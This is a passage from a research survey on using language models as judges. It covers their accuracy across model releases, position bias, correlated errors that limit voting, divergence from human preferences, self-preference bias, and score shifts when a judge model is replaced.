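The researchers compared each model with the next one using McNemar's test. The test uses only the items that one judge got right and the other got wrong, and checks whether they favor one judge more than chance would explain. After a correction for 18 tests, only the step from 1.7B to 4B remained significant, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and none was significant even before the correction.

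The MiniMax releases may still differ as judges, because a few hundred items are too few to detect a gain of one or two points. MiniMax also trained the series mainly for work as agents, so the improvements may be in skills other than judging. The judges still had room to improve on PandaLM, where the best one reached a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.92 for human raters. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge's kappa of 0.62 was already above the human 0.56, so those labels are too noisy to show much further progress.

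### More consistent verdicts

Capability has a clearer effect on position flips, where the judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places. On LLMBar, Qwen3 1.7B flipped on 32% of pairs and the MiniMax models on 12% to 15%. Harmless padding was also much less likely to sway the MiniMax models. But M2.7, the newest release, still flipped on 14.7% of pairs, so evaluators need to show even a strong judge the answers in both orders.

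Among the eight Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, the more accurate ones tended to have lower flip rates (a correlation of −0.96). Part of that link is automatic, because a judge that changes its verdict between the two orders must be wrong in one of them.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) found a similar pattern with two Gemma-4 models of about 4B and 31B. The models judged which argument was better in 15,000 pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a pair as resolved only if the same argument won twice. The small judge left 33.5% of pairs unresolved and the large one 10.7%. On the resolved pairs, the small judge chose the argument that people rated higher 78.5% of the time, and the large one did so only slightly more often, at 80.4%.

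Those two percentages cover different sets of pairs, which makes the judges look more alike than they are. The large judge gave a correct and stable verdict on about 72% of all pairs (0.893 × 0.804), compared with 52% for the small one (0.665 × 0.785), mainly because it reached a stable verdict on many more pairs. On pairs where people had only a slight preference, however, even the stable verdicts were only slightly better than chance for both judges, at 55% and 57%.

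### Successive releases as relevance judges

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied judges that grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. One prompt, UMBRELA, asks for the grade directly. Another, EXAM, has the judge rate how well the passage answers a list of questions about the query, and the grade is calculated from these ratings.

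The table shows how often the grade exactly matched the human one on queries from a 2019 search evaluation.

| Change of judge | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 45.1% → 54.1% | 44.6% → 52.7% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 58.1% → 36.1% | 47.9% → 56.4% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% → 35.9% | 7.6% → 31.1% |

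The same upgrade could raise agreement with human grades under one prompt and lower it under the other. Progress was also uneven. With EXAM, the intermediate model Qwen3-8B matched only 15.2% of the human grades.

Some of the losses reflect a change in how the judge uses the scale. With UMBRELA, Qwen's exact matches with the human grades fell by 22 points, but its correlation with them stayed almost the same (0.535 and 0.544). The newer model therefore ordered the passages about as well as the old one but gave them different grades.

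An upgrade can also lose correct verdicts while raising the average. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better than version 3.1 overall with UMBRELA, but it got 5.7% of the passages wrong that the older version had graded correctly. For the change from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, the figure was 28%. (The paper describes these as shares of the older model's correct grades, but they fit its accuracy figures only as shares of all passages.)

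To find out why, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the lost verdicts within the Gemini Flash family, and they checked 50 of its classifications by hand. With UMBRELA, the most common problem was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail (31%). With EXAM, the judge treated slightly relevant passages as irrelevant in a third of the losses, and in 18% its final grade contradicted its own sound reasoning.

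Rewriting the prompts for each new model might have recovered some of these losses. The study shows that switching to a newer model without changing anything else, as many organizations would, does not reliably produce a better judge.

### Agreement with readers and between models

Human labels collected for a study partly reflect the instructions raters received. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, avoided this by using passages people had highlighted for their own purposes on Glasp, the platform where both researchers work. The data contained 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 web documents. Eighteen models ranked the sentences of each document by importance, and each model's top fifth counted as its choices.

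Highlighting is only a proxy for judging. Both involve deciding what matters in a text, but a reader may highlight a sentence to quote it later, and nobody asked the readers which of two answers was better.

Simply counting shared sentences would be misleading, because two people who both tend to mark short sentences near the start will agree often without caring about the same content. The researchers therefore controlled for position and length:

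1. They take the same number of sentences from each party, b, equal to a fifth of the document. If a reader marked more than b, they draw b of them at random.
2. They count how many sentences the two sets share.
3. They repeatedly replace the sentences in each set with random ones of similar position and length, and calculate how many the two sets would then share on average.
4. They subtract this expected number from the actual one and divide by b.

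excess agreement = (actual overlap − expected overlap) / b

On the median document, each reader or model chooses 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers choose 4.1 of the same sentences, and position and length explain about 3.5 of those. Dividing the remaining 0.6 by 14 gives an excess agreement of about 0.04. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 choose 8.7 of the same sentences, of which position and length explain 5.9, so their excess agreement is 0.20. This pair is unusually close, as the median excess agreement for all pairs of models was 0.093.

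| | Models from 2024 | Models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with readers | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| Agreement with each other | 0.056 | 0.178 |

The 2026 models agreed with readers almost three times as much as the 2024 models did, which partly supports the hopeful view. But agreement with readers stopped near 0.04, the level of agreement between two readers, while agreement between models rose far higher. The best of the 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.047 with readers, which is not reliably higher than 0.04. Four GPT models that the researchers added after the main analysis, including GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 0.029 and 0.042. The newer models were also more often large and closed, so the study can't separate the effect of age from that of size.

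One reason for the plateau is that readers differ, so no single set of sentences can match all of them well. The researchers estimated the highest achievable score by using the combined choices of six readers to predict another reader's choices. The estimate was 0.056, but only 15 documents had enough readers to be included. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84% of that limit and the median model only 37%, so typical models still have room to improve.

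Part of the high agreement between models comes from the procedure, because the researchers used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they selected the models' sentences in the same random way, agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.20 to 0.12, still three times the human level. The models may also have agreed more because they shared an instruction, while the readers had none.

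Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they share a mistake. If two models both predicted exactly which sentences most readers would mark, they would agree almost perfectly with each other but only modestly with any one reader. Finding shared mistakes requires items with a known answer or a human judgment.

### Shared errors

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes in 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers' measure removes the agreement expected from their accuracy, in the same way as Cohen's kappa. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

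Researchers compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The study measured mistakes in answering questions, but judges that share a false belief are also likely to accept the same wrong answer.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, provides direct evidence of shared judging errors. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, did the same.

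Capability clearly mattered at the lower end. The three smallest judges matched people on 26% to 32% of verdicts, partly because they often failed to give a valid verdict. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 69%, but always choosing the most common label would have scored 66%, because most truthfulness and safety labels were ties. The ranking also depended on the criterion. On overall quality, Qwen3-32B did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on a measure that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts.

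The five best judges agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.46, but with people at only 0.28. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. In most of these cases, the judges preferred one answer and the annotator saw a tie.

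Only one annotator labeled each pair, so the study can't show how often people agree with each other, and some of the judges' apparent errors may be the annotator's. But annotator mistakes alone would not explain why the judges so often picked a winner where the annotator marked a tie. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that the judges' explanations did little to help people spot errors. People who read explanations for wrong verdicts could tell which verdict the judge had given in 87% of cases, but the explanation pointed to the right verdict in only 2%.

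### Why more votes add little

If a judge's errors were independent, an evaluator could remove many of them by taking a majority vote. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the majority of three independent votes would be right 78% of the time, and the majority of five would be right 84% of the time. Voting doesn't work if the votes are wrong on the same items.

Yang and colleagues tested this by sampling several verdicts from the same judge. With one, three and five votes, Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. They explain the small gains with a formula that uses the judge's average accuracy, p, and the correlation between errors on the same item, ρ. Each item has its own probability q that a vote on it will be correct, and q varies between items according to a beta distribution:

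q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

The jury's accuracy is the chance that most of its votes are correct, averaged over all values of q. If ρ is close to 0, q is close to p on every item, and voting helps about as much as it would with independent votes. If ρ is close to 1, q is almost always near 0 or 1, so the judge is nearly always right on some items and nearly always wrong on the others, and repeating the question adds little.

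With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, s is about 0.43. Three votes then give an accuracy of 70.4% and five votes 70.6%, compared with 70% for one vote. The measured correlations on LLMBar were close to 0.7 for the MiniMax judges (0.66 to 0.71) and higher for Qwen3 (0.94 to 0.97). The corrected formula's estimates were typically within 1 point of the jury's actual accuracy, while estimates that assumed independence were off by 8 to 9 points. The researchers estimated ρ from the same votes, which makes a close fit easier.

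Mixing judges from different developers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, and the correct answer was the majority label of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

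effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli estimated that panels of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task.

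The panel reached 72.0% accuracy, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Choosing one judge per family didn't help, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different families. In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the five best judges did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. An evaluator needs human labels to identify the best judge, but using that judge alone is then often as good as using all nine.

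Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate their verdicts. Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7% on LLMBar, no better than the 90.0% GLM-5.1 reached alone.

### Which tasks benefit

Strong judges agree with one another most when they have a correct answer to compare with. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles from a public website and the answers their creators accepted. A program first checks whether a model's answer matches the accepted one exactly. If it doesn't, a judge decides whether the two mean the same thing. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of these decisions. Switching between them changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points.

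Weaker judges did worse. Llama 3.1 8B gave scores 14 points higher than Opus 4.8 did, and Qwen3-14B gave scores 8 points lower. Capability therefore helps until the judge can reliably compare two answers, and adds little after that. The reference answer can then matter more than the judge, as correcting poorly extracted references changed scores by up to 2.8 points. Sharma and colleagues compared the judges only with each other, so a mistake that all three shared would not show up.

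Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, compared different kinds of task within one experiment. They trained reward models of 1.5B to 72B on 15 million pairs of forum answers, using the forum's votes as preferences. The effect of size depended on the test:

- Larger models got steadily better at spotting planted flaws, such as factual errors or answers that drift off topic.
- On mathematics, coding and other questions with a correct answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while smaller ones often gained little or nothing from more training data.
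- On subjective preferences, there was no clear trend with size.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger models paid less attention to style, while the people and AI models that supplied the subjective labels often favored longer or richer answers. A judge that got better at ignoring style could therefore agree less with the labels. The models had also learned from forum users, whose tastes may differ from those of the people who labeled the tests.

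These studies suggest that a more capable judge is worth paying for when judging depends on noticing something a careful person could check, such as a wrong answer, a planted flaw or a missed instruction. It is also less likely to change its verdict when the answers swap places. The benefit is much less certain when the verdict depends on taste, when people themselves are almost evenly split, or when the judge must use a grading scale exactly as people do. In safety judging, Alloula and colleagues found that general capability did not consistently predict agreement with people. For such tasks, an evaluator should compare candidate judges, including a smaller and cheaper one, on human labels from the task itself. On PandaLM, Qwen3 1.7B matched people about as often as the 32B model did.

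## What capable judges prefer that people do not

When a judge and people choose different answers, the judge may have made a mistake that a careful person could point out. The two may also prefer different qualities in an answer, or the human choices may be so inconsistent that no judge could match them. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the agreement rate alone. They have to look at what kind of answer each side prefers, and how consistently.

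### A judge that nearly always chose the same kind of story

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with stories by models without that training. It compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The models wrote stories of about 500 words from 20 premises, such as a dragon that kidnaps a maid instead of a princess. GPT-5 wrote one story per premise at each of two levels of reasoning effort, so there were 60 pairs of stories.

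Seven students of English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model had written which story. They chose the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and then their overall favorite, with no ties allowed.

The judge was an ensemble of five model and prompt combinations, three of them built on Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers compared several candidates' scores with human ratings from an older study of 97 stories, and kept the candidate that correlated best for each of the five qualities. The average correlation was 0.644, compared with about 0.51 for the older study's own judge. The ensemble scored each new story from 1 to 5 on every quality, and the story with the higher average counted as its choice.

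| Matchup (20 pairs each) | Human votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The two columns count different things, which slightly exaggerates the contrast. If each reader independently chose the reasoning model's story 55% of the time, the majority of seven readers would choose it in about 61% of pairs, still far below 98%. In the DeepSeek pairs, the judge's overall choice matched the human majority only 30% of the time.

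Across all the questions, two readers made the same choice 53.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.070. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 36.7% of pairs and another in 80%.

The researchers attribute this mainly to differences in taste. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice closely followed at least one of the five qualities, and which quality mattered most varied from reader to reader. But the data can't separate taste from noise in the readers' judgments, because nobody judged a pair twice. A reader's answers about one pair can fit together even if the reader would choose differently a week later. The researchers also mention three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, but this is weak evidence of shared standards, because seven people flipping coins would all agree on about one pair in 60.

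The study had so few pairs and readers that it could reliably detect a human preference in one matchup only if it was at least 13 points away from an even split. It doesn't establish that people prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4o, or DeepSeek-V3 to R1. The judge's preference still clearly differs from people's, since its rates lie above the 95% interval for the human votes in all three matchups. The judge was wrong about what readers would choose, because it nearly always favored one side where people were divided. The study doesn't settle whether the reasoning models' stories are better.

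Sentence length explains part of the judge's preference. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and the judge tended to find stories with shorter sentences more engaging (a correlation of −0.70). The readers also leaned towards the story with shorter sentences, so they partly share this preference. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of almost the same length, and the judge still chose R1's story in 19 of 20 pairs.

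### Why the earlier validation did not carry over

The 97 older stories came from Reddit users and 2023 models, many of them weak. This wide range in quality makes high agreement easier to reach, as with the six models in the MT-Bench study. The new pairs required a choice between two competent stories, and even the human judgments used as the standard were less reliable. In the older study, about 60% of the variation in the average rating of five readers reflected real differences between stories. The researchers estimate 27% for five readers of the new pairs.

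A small, consistent error also matters more in close comparisons. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge scored R1's stories only 0.21 points higher than V3's on average. An error of that size would barely affect a correlation across stories that range from poor to excellent, but it can determine which story the judge prefers in nearly every pair of otherwise almost equal stories.

The older collection also predates the reasoning models, so it could not show how the judge would react to any distinctive features of their writing. The correlation of 0.644 is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best candidate for each quality using the same ratings from which they calculated the correlation.

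A more useful validation set would contain recent outputs from the systems under test, in pairs as close in quality as those the judge will compare in use. Evaluators can then check whether the judge's errors favor one system, a bias that a correlation over all outputs can hide.

### Charts, speed and statistical care

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had a practical stake in the answer. Users of its website submit a dataset and a question, two anonymous models each produce a full report, and the user votes for one. The researchers collected 2,038 votes and had three judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro) evaluate 500 of the pairs. Each judge agreed with the user on 66% to 67% of those pairs.

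The table shows how often users and judges chose the report with more of a given feature, excluding ties. A tool call is a single action by the model, such as running a program or opening a file.

| Feature of the chosen report | Users | Average of the judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 points |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 points |
| Finished sooner | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 points |
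| More files produced | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 points |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 points |

Users and judges differed by only 2.9 points on word count, so the users' preference for more pages may come from the figures, which take up space.

The gaps for figures and pages may be much smaller than they look. Across all 2,038 pairs, users chose the report with more figures 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4% of the time. A random sample of 500 would rarely differ this much from the full set, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Compared with the full set of votes, the judges' preference for figures would be about as strong as the users'.

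Users and judges differed on speed, most likely because only the users had to wait for the reports. Both still usually chose the slower report, probably because longer runs produced more complete analyses.

Users may be wrong in some of their disagreements with the judges. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, while users chose it in 40.5%. In one pair, the data came from a study of survival times in which some outcomes were still unknown. All three judges chose the report by GPT-5.6 Terra, while the user chose the one with stronger charts. Two of the judges explained that GPT-5.6 Terra's report handled the unknown outcomes properly and did not treat a non-significant result as proof of no difference.

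This evidence is limited because there are only 37 pairs and the judges themselves decided which report was more correct. A statistician would have to check the reports to settle whether the judges or the users were right. If the judges were right, adjusting them to match the users' votes would make them better at predicting what users like but worse at recognizing sound analysis.

### Length and citations

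AI judges have a well-known bias toward longer answers, but longer answers often contain more information. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from that of information. They took 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions that researchers had voted on, and had four open models judge the same pairs. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature of an answer affected its chance of winning when the other features stayed the same. The features included length, the number and variety of citations, and how much of the answer's content was missing from the other answer.

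Length had no clear effect on the human votes, but people favored answers with content that the other answer lacked. An increase of one standard deviation in such content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points. All four judges rewarded this content more strongly than people did. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B also strongly favored longer answers, even with content held constant. This preference looks like an error, since the researchers who voted did not share it. Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one of the four trained specifically as a reward model, showed almost no preference for length.

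Telling the judges not to favor longer answers had almost no effect. They kept at least 97% of their verdicts, so an instruction in the prompt does not reliably correct this preference.

People preferred answers with fewer citations from a wider variety of sources. The judges valued variety more than people did. It raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 8 points per standard deviation for the judges, compared with 1.8 for people. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered that chance by 12.8 points for Skywork, compared with 3.5 for people. The human voters could open the cited papers but the judges could not, so a judge may reward a varied list of sources that don't support the answer. The study didn't check how often that happened.

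### Finding preferences that nobody thought to test

Studies of length or citations begin with a suspicion. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, looked for preferences without naming them in advance. They used 27,734 pairs of answers with human votes, after removing questions with an objectively correct answer, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge the pairs. The method then has five steps:

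1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning and style. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ.
2. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few of its 32 features, about four at a time. The restriction encourages each feature to represent one recognizable contrast, such as refusing a request instead of answering it.
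3. For each feature, GPT-5.1 reads the five pairs in which it is strongest and proposes a description in words.
4. GPT-5 mini reads 100 other pairs and decides which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep the description only if these decisions match the feature's values more often than chance would explain.
5. For each judge, and for the human voters, a regression estimates how much the feature affects the choice.

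The regression in the last step is:

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + βD + γL)

D is 1 if the first answer has more of the feature and 0 if the second does. L is the difference in length, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The feature's effect is the average change in P when D goes from 0 to 1 and L stays the same. For example, with α = −0.1, β = 0.4 and L = 0, the first answer's chance of winning rises from 47.5% to 57.4%, an effect of about 10 percentage points.

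Of the 32 features, 18 had descriptions that passed the check. One described a focus on concrete structures and measurable processes instead of flexibility and uncertainty. All three judges favored it, while people slightly preferred the opposite. People were also at least 7 points more favorable than the judges to answers that framed a situation as a challenge and a chance for personal growth instead of discussing emotions and empathy. These are differences of taste, because neither kind of answer is wrong.

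Refusals are harder to classify. The effect of fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request was about 6 points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people. The judges favored refusals too much if the standard is what users vote for, but they may have been right if it is a company's safety policy.

On Reddit questions about academic life, GPT-5.1 favored long, formal answers, while people preferred concise, informal ones. On legal questions, it disfavored answers that pointed to outside resources, which people rated highly. These results need more caution because GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit votes only about 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Either its preferences were largely opposed to the voters' or there was a problem with the data.

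The method also leaves much of the judges' behavior unexplained. The 32 features predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. Neural networks trained directly on the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of their 32 features had a description that passed the check. The readable features can therefore suggest what to test next, but an evaluator can't treat them as a complete list of a judge's biases.

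### Why self-preference is hard to measure

A judge shows self-preference when it favors its own answers more than their quality warrants. A judge that often chooses its own answers may be choosing correctly. If a model writes the better answer to 70 of 100 questions, a perfect judge would choose the model's answers to those 70, and the model has no self-preference if it makes the same choices.

Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. But in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't, the two answers differed in how they handled an inappropriate or harmful request. Part of the gap is therefore probably a preference about refusals that GPT-5.1 would have no matter who wrote the answers.

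*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts with a reference verdict from three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while the reference models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, undervalued its own answers. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would have made Qwen look slightly biased towards itself.

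Their measure is the difference between the judge's rate and the reference rate:

self-preference = average of [σ(q + b) − σ(q)]

Here q is how much better the judge's own answer really is, and b is the extra advantage the judge gives it. The subtraction removes most, but not all, of the effect of quality. With b = 0.5, the measure is 12 points when the answers are equally good (q = 0) but only 2 points when the judge's own answer is far better (q = 3).

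On this measure, small models favored their own answers much more than large ones did. Llama 3.1 8B favored its own answers by 21.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the 70B version. Among Qwen2.5 models paired with Llama 3.1 70B, the 0.5B model favored its own answers by 41.7 points and the 14B model by 2.1.

Incompetence may explain some of that pattern. Suppose a tiny model's answers should win 5% of the time. If it judges by flipping a coin, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and appear to have a 45-point self-preference despite having none. The smallest differences are uncertain too. In a check on 100 pairs, the reference models agreed with human annotators on 74%, and their overall win rate differed from the human one by 3 points, so a self-preference of 2 points is within that margin.

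### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove quality from the comparison altogether. They tested 20 models on 100 everyday questions in four steps:

1. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.
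2. Each model compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. The researchers counted a choice only if the model picked the same answer both times.
3. Each model also compared pairs of equally good answers by other models. One answer in each pair was the designated target, and the rate at which the model chose it in both orders served as the baseline.
4. Subtracting the baseline from the model's rate of choosing its own answers gives its self-preference.

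| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

The baselines are below 50% because the models often changed their choice when the answers swapped places.

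Eight of the 20 models significantly favored their own answers, and nine significantly favored those of others. Each model also judged 100 pairs of answers with a large difference in quality, to test whether it could judge at all. Llama 3.2 3B had a self-preference of almost exactly zero, but it picked the better answer in only 51% of these easy pairs, which is close to chance, so its lack of self-preference doesn't show that it judged fairly. Of the 13 models that got at least 80% right, six favored themselves by more than 8 points, four favored others by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral. Models that wrote better answers were not consistently less biased.

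This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that larger models are less biased. However, the studies tested different models, and the newer study screens out judges that appear biased only because they can't tell good answers from bad ones. High capability may remove that kind of error without making a judge neutral about its own work.

Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that the baseline also removes a judge's general preferences for certain styles, but this is doubtful. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so the baseline should be about half the rate at which the model makes a stable choice, whatever style it prefers. A model that prefers headings in anyone's answers and uses many itself will choose its own answers more often than the baseline, even if it gives them no special treatment. The measure therefore can't distinguish favoritism from a style preference that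 the model applies both when it writes and when it judges.

The judgment that two answers are equally good also comes from AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini. On a deliberately difficult set of answers, they agreed with three human experts 79.8% of the time on whether a pair was equal. Claude's negative result could mean that it undervalues its own answers, or that GPT-5 and Gemini overrate them.

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models against a human standard of quality by giving them its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is an error of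 judgment by Epoch's standard. This error may not be specific to the models' own work, because a model that missed what made the human version better might also prefer another model's output to it.

### Reducing self-preference

If a shared style causes part of the bias, giving both answers the same style should reduce it. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style. The attractive style reduced Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the humorous one reduced Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4 to 5.9. The remaining bias may come from the content of the answers. Rewriting is risky in ordinary evaluations because people may care about style as well as content.

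Yang, Hu and colleagues changed the prompt instead. The judge had to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. This makes it harder for one attractive feature to decide the comparison. Across four models with a strong self-preference, the bias fell by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9% and the others' by much less. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before the verdict was less effective and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

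Self-preference should matter least when the judge has a correct answer to compare with, as in the puzzle study by Sharma and colleagues. For open-ended answers, an evaluator can leave out judges related to any of the systems under test, but an unrelated judge may still favor a system whose style resembles its own.

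## What changes when a new version of a judge replaces the old one

AI companies replace their models every few months, and evaluators who use those models as judges have to switch to the new versions. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive versions review the same submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, with the same prompt. In one sample, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the papers as acceptable, while Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 12% as acceptable. Of the human reviews of these papers, 31% favored acceptance.

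The two versions agreed more on the relative quality of papers. On 57 other papers, their estimates of where each paper ranked among all submissions correlated at 0.73. They differed mainly in how good a paper had to be to pass, so a threshold chosen for the old version would reject far too many papers if used with the new one.

Even a more accurate judge can therefore disrupt a system built around the old one's scores. Yang and colleagues point out that accuracy alone doesn't show why results changed after a replacement. The right fix depends on what kind of change took place.

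### Three ways a score can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score with a simple model:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of an output on each of several criteria, and w is the weight of each criterion. The judge multiplies each assessment by its weight, then sums the results and an offset, b. The function g converts the total into a score on the judge's scale, with a higher total giving a higher score. A new version can have a different b, w or g.

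Suppose the old version of a judge scores research proposals by averaging their soundness and novelty. The table shows five invented proposals and three possible replacements for it. The stricter version scores everything one point lower. The reweighted version counts soundness for 75% of the score and novelty for 25%. The flattened version compresses the scale so much that every proposal's score rounds to 6.

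| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Stricter | Reweighted | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | | | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The stricter version ranks the proposals in the same order but scores each one a point lower, so an evaluator can recalibrate by subtracting a point from the old scores or lowering the pass mark by one.

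The reweighted version ranks the proposals differently, and no formula can convert the old scores into the new ones. Proposals B and C both scored 7 with the old judge, but they now score 8 and 6. Any formula would turn both 7s into the same number, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. The evaluator has to rescore the proposals with the new judge or keep using the old one.

The flattened version's scores no longer give any information about which proposal is better, so the evaluator should keep it out of use.

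Comparing averages would be misleading here because the average falls by a full point for the stricter version, which is the easiest to repair, but barely moves for the other two.

Zhang and Yang prove a general version of this result. If the new weights are the old ones multiplied by some positive number c, a conversion from old scores to new ones exists:

new score = g_new(c × (g_old⁻¹(old score) − b_old) + b_new)

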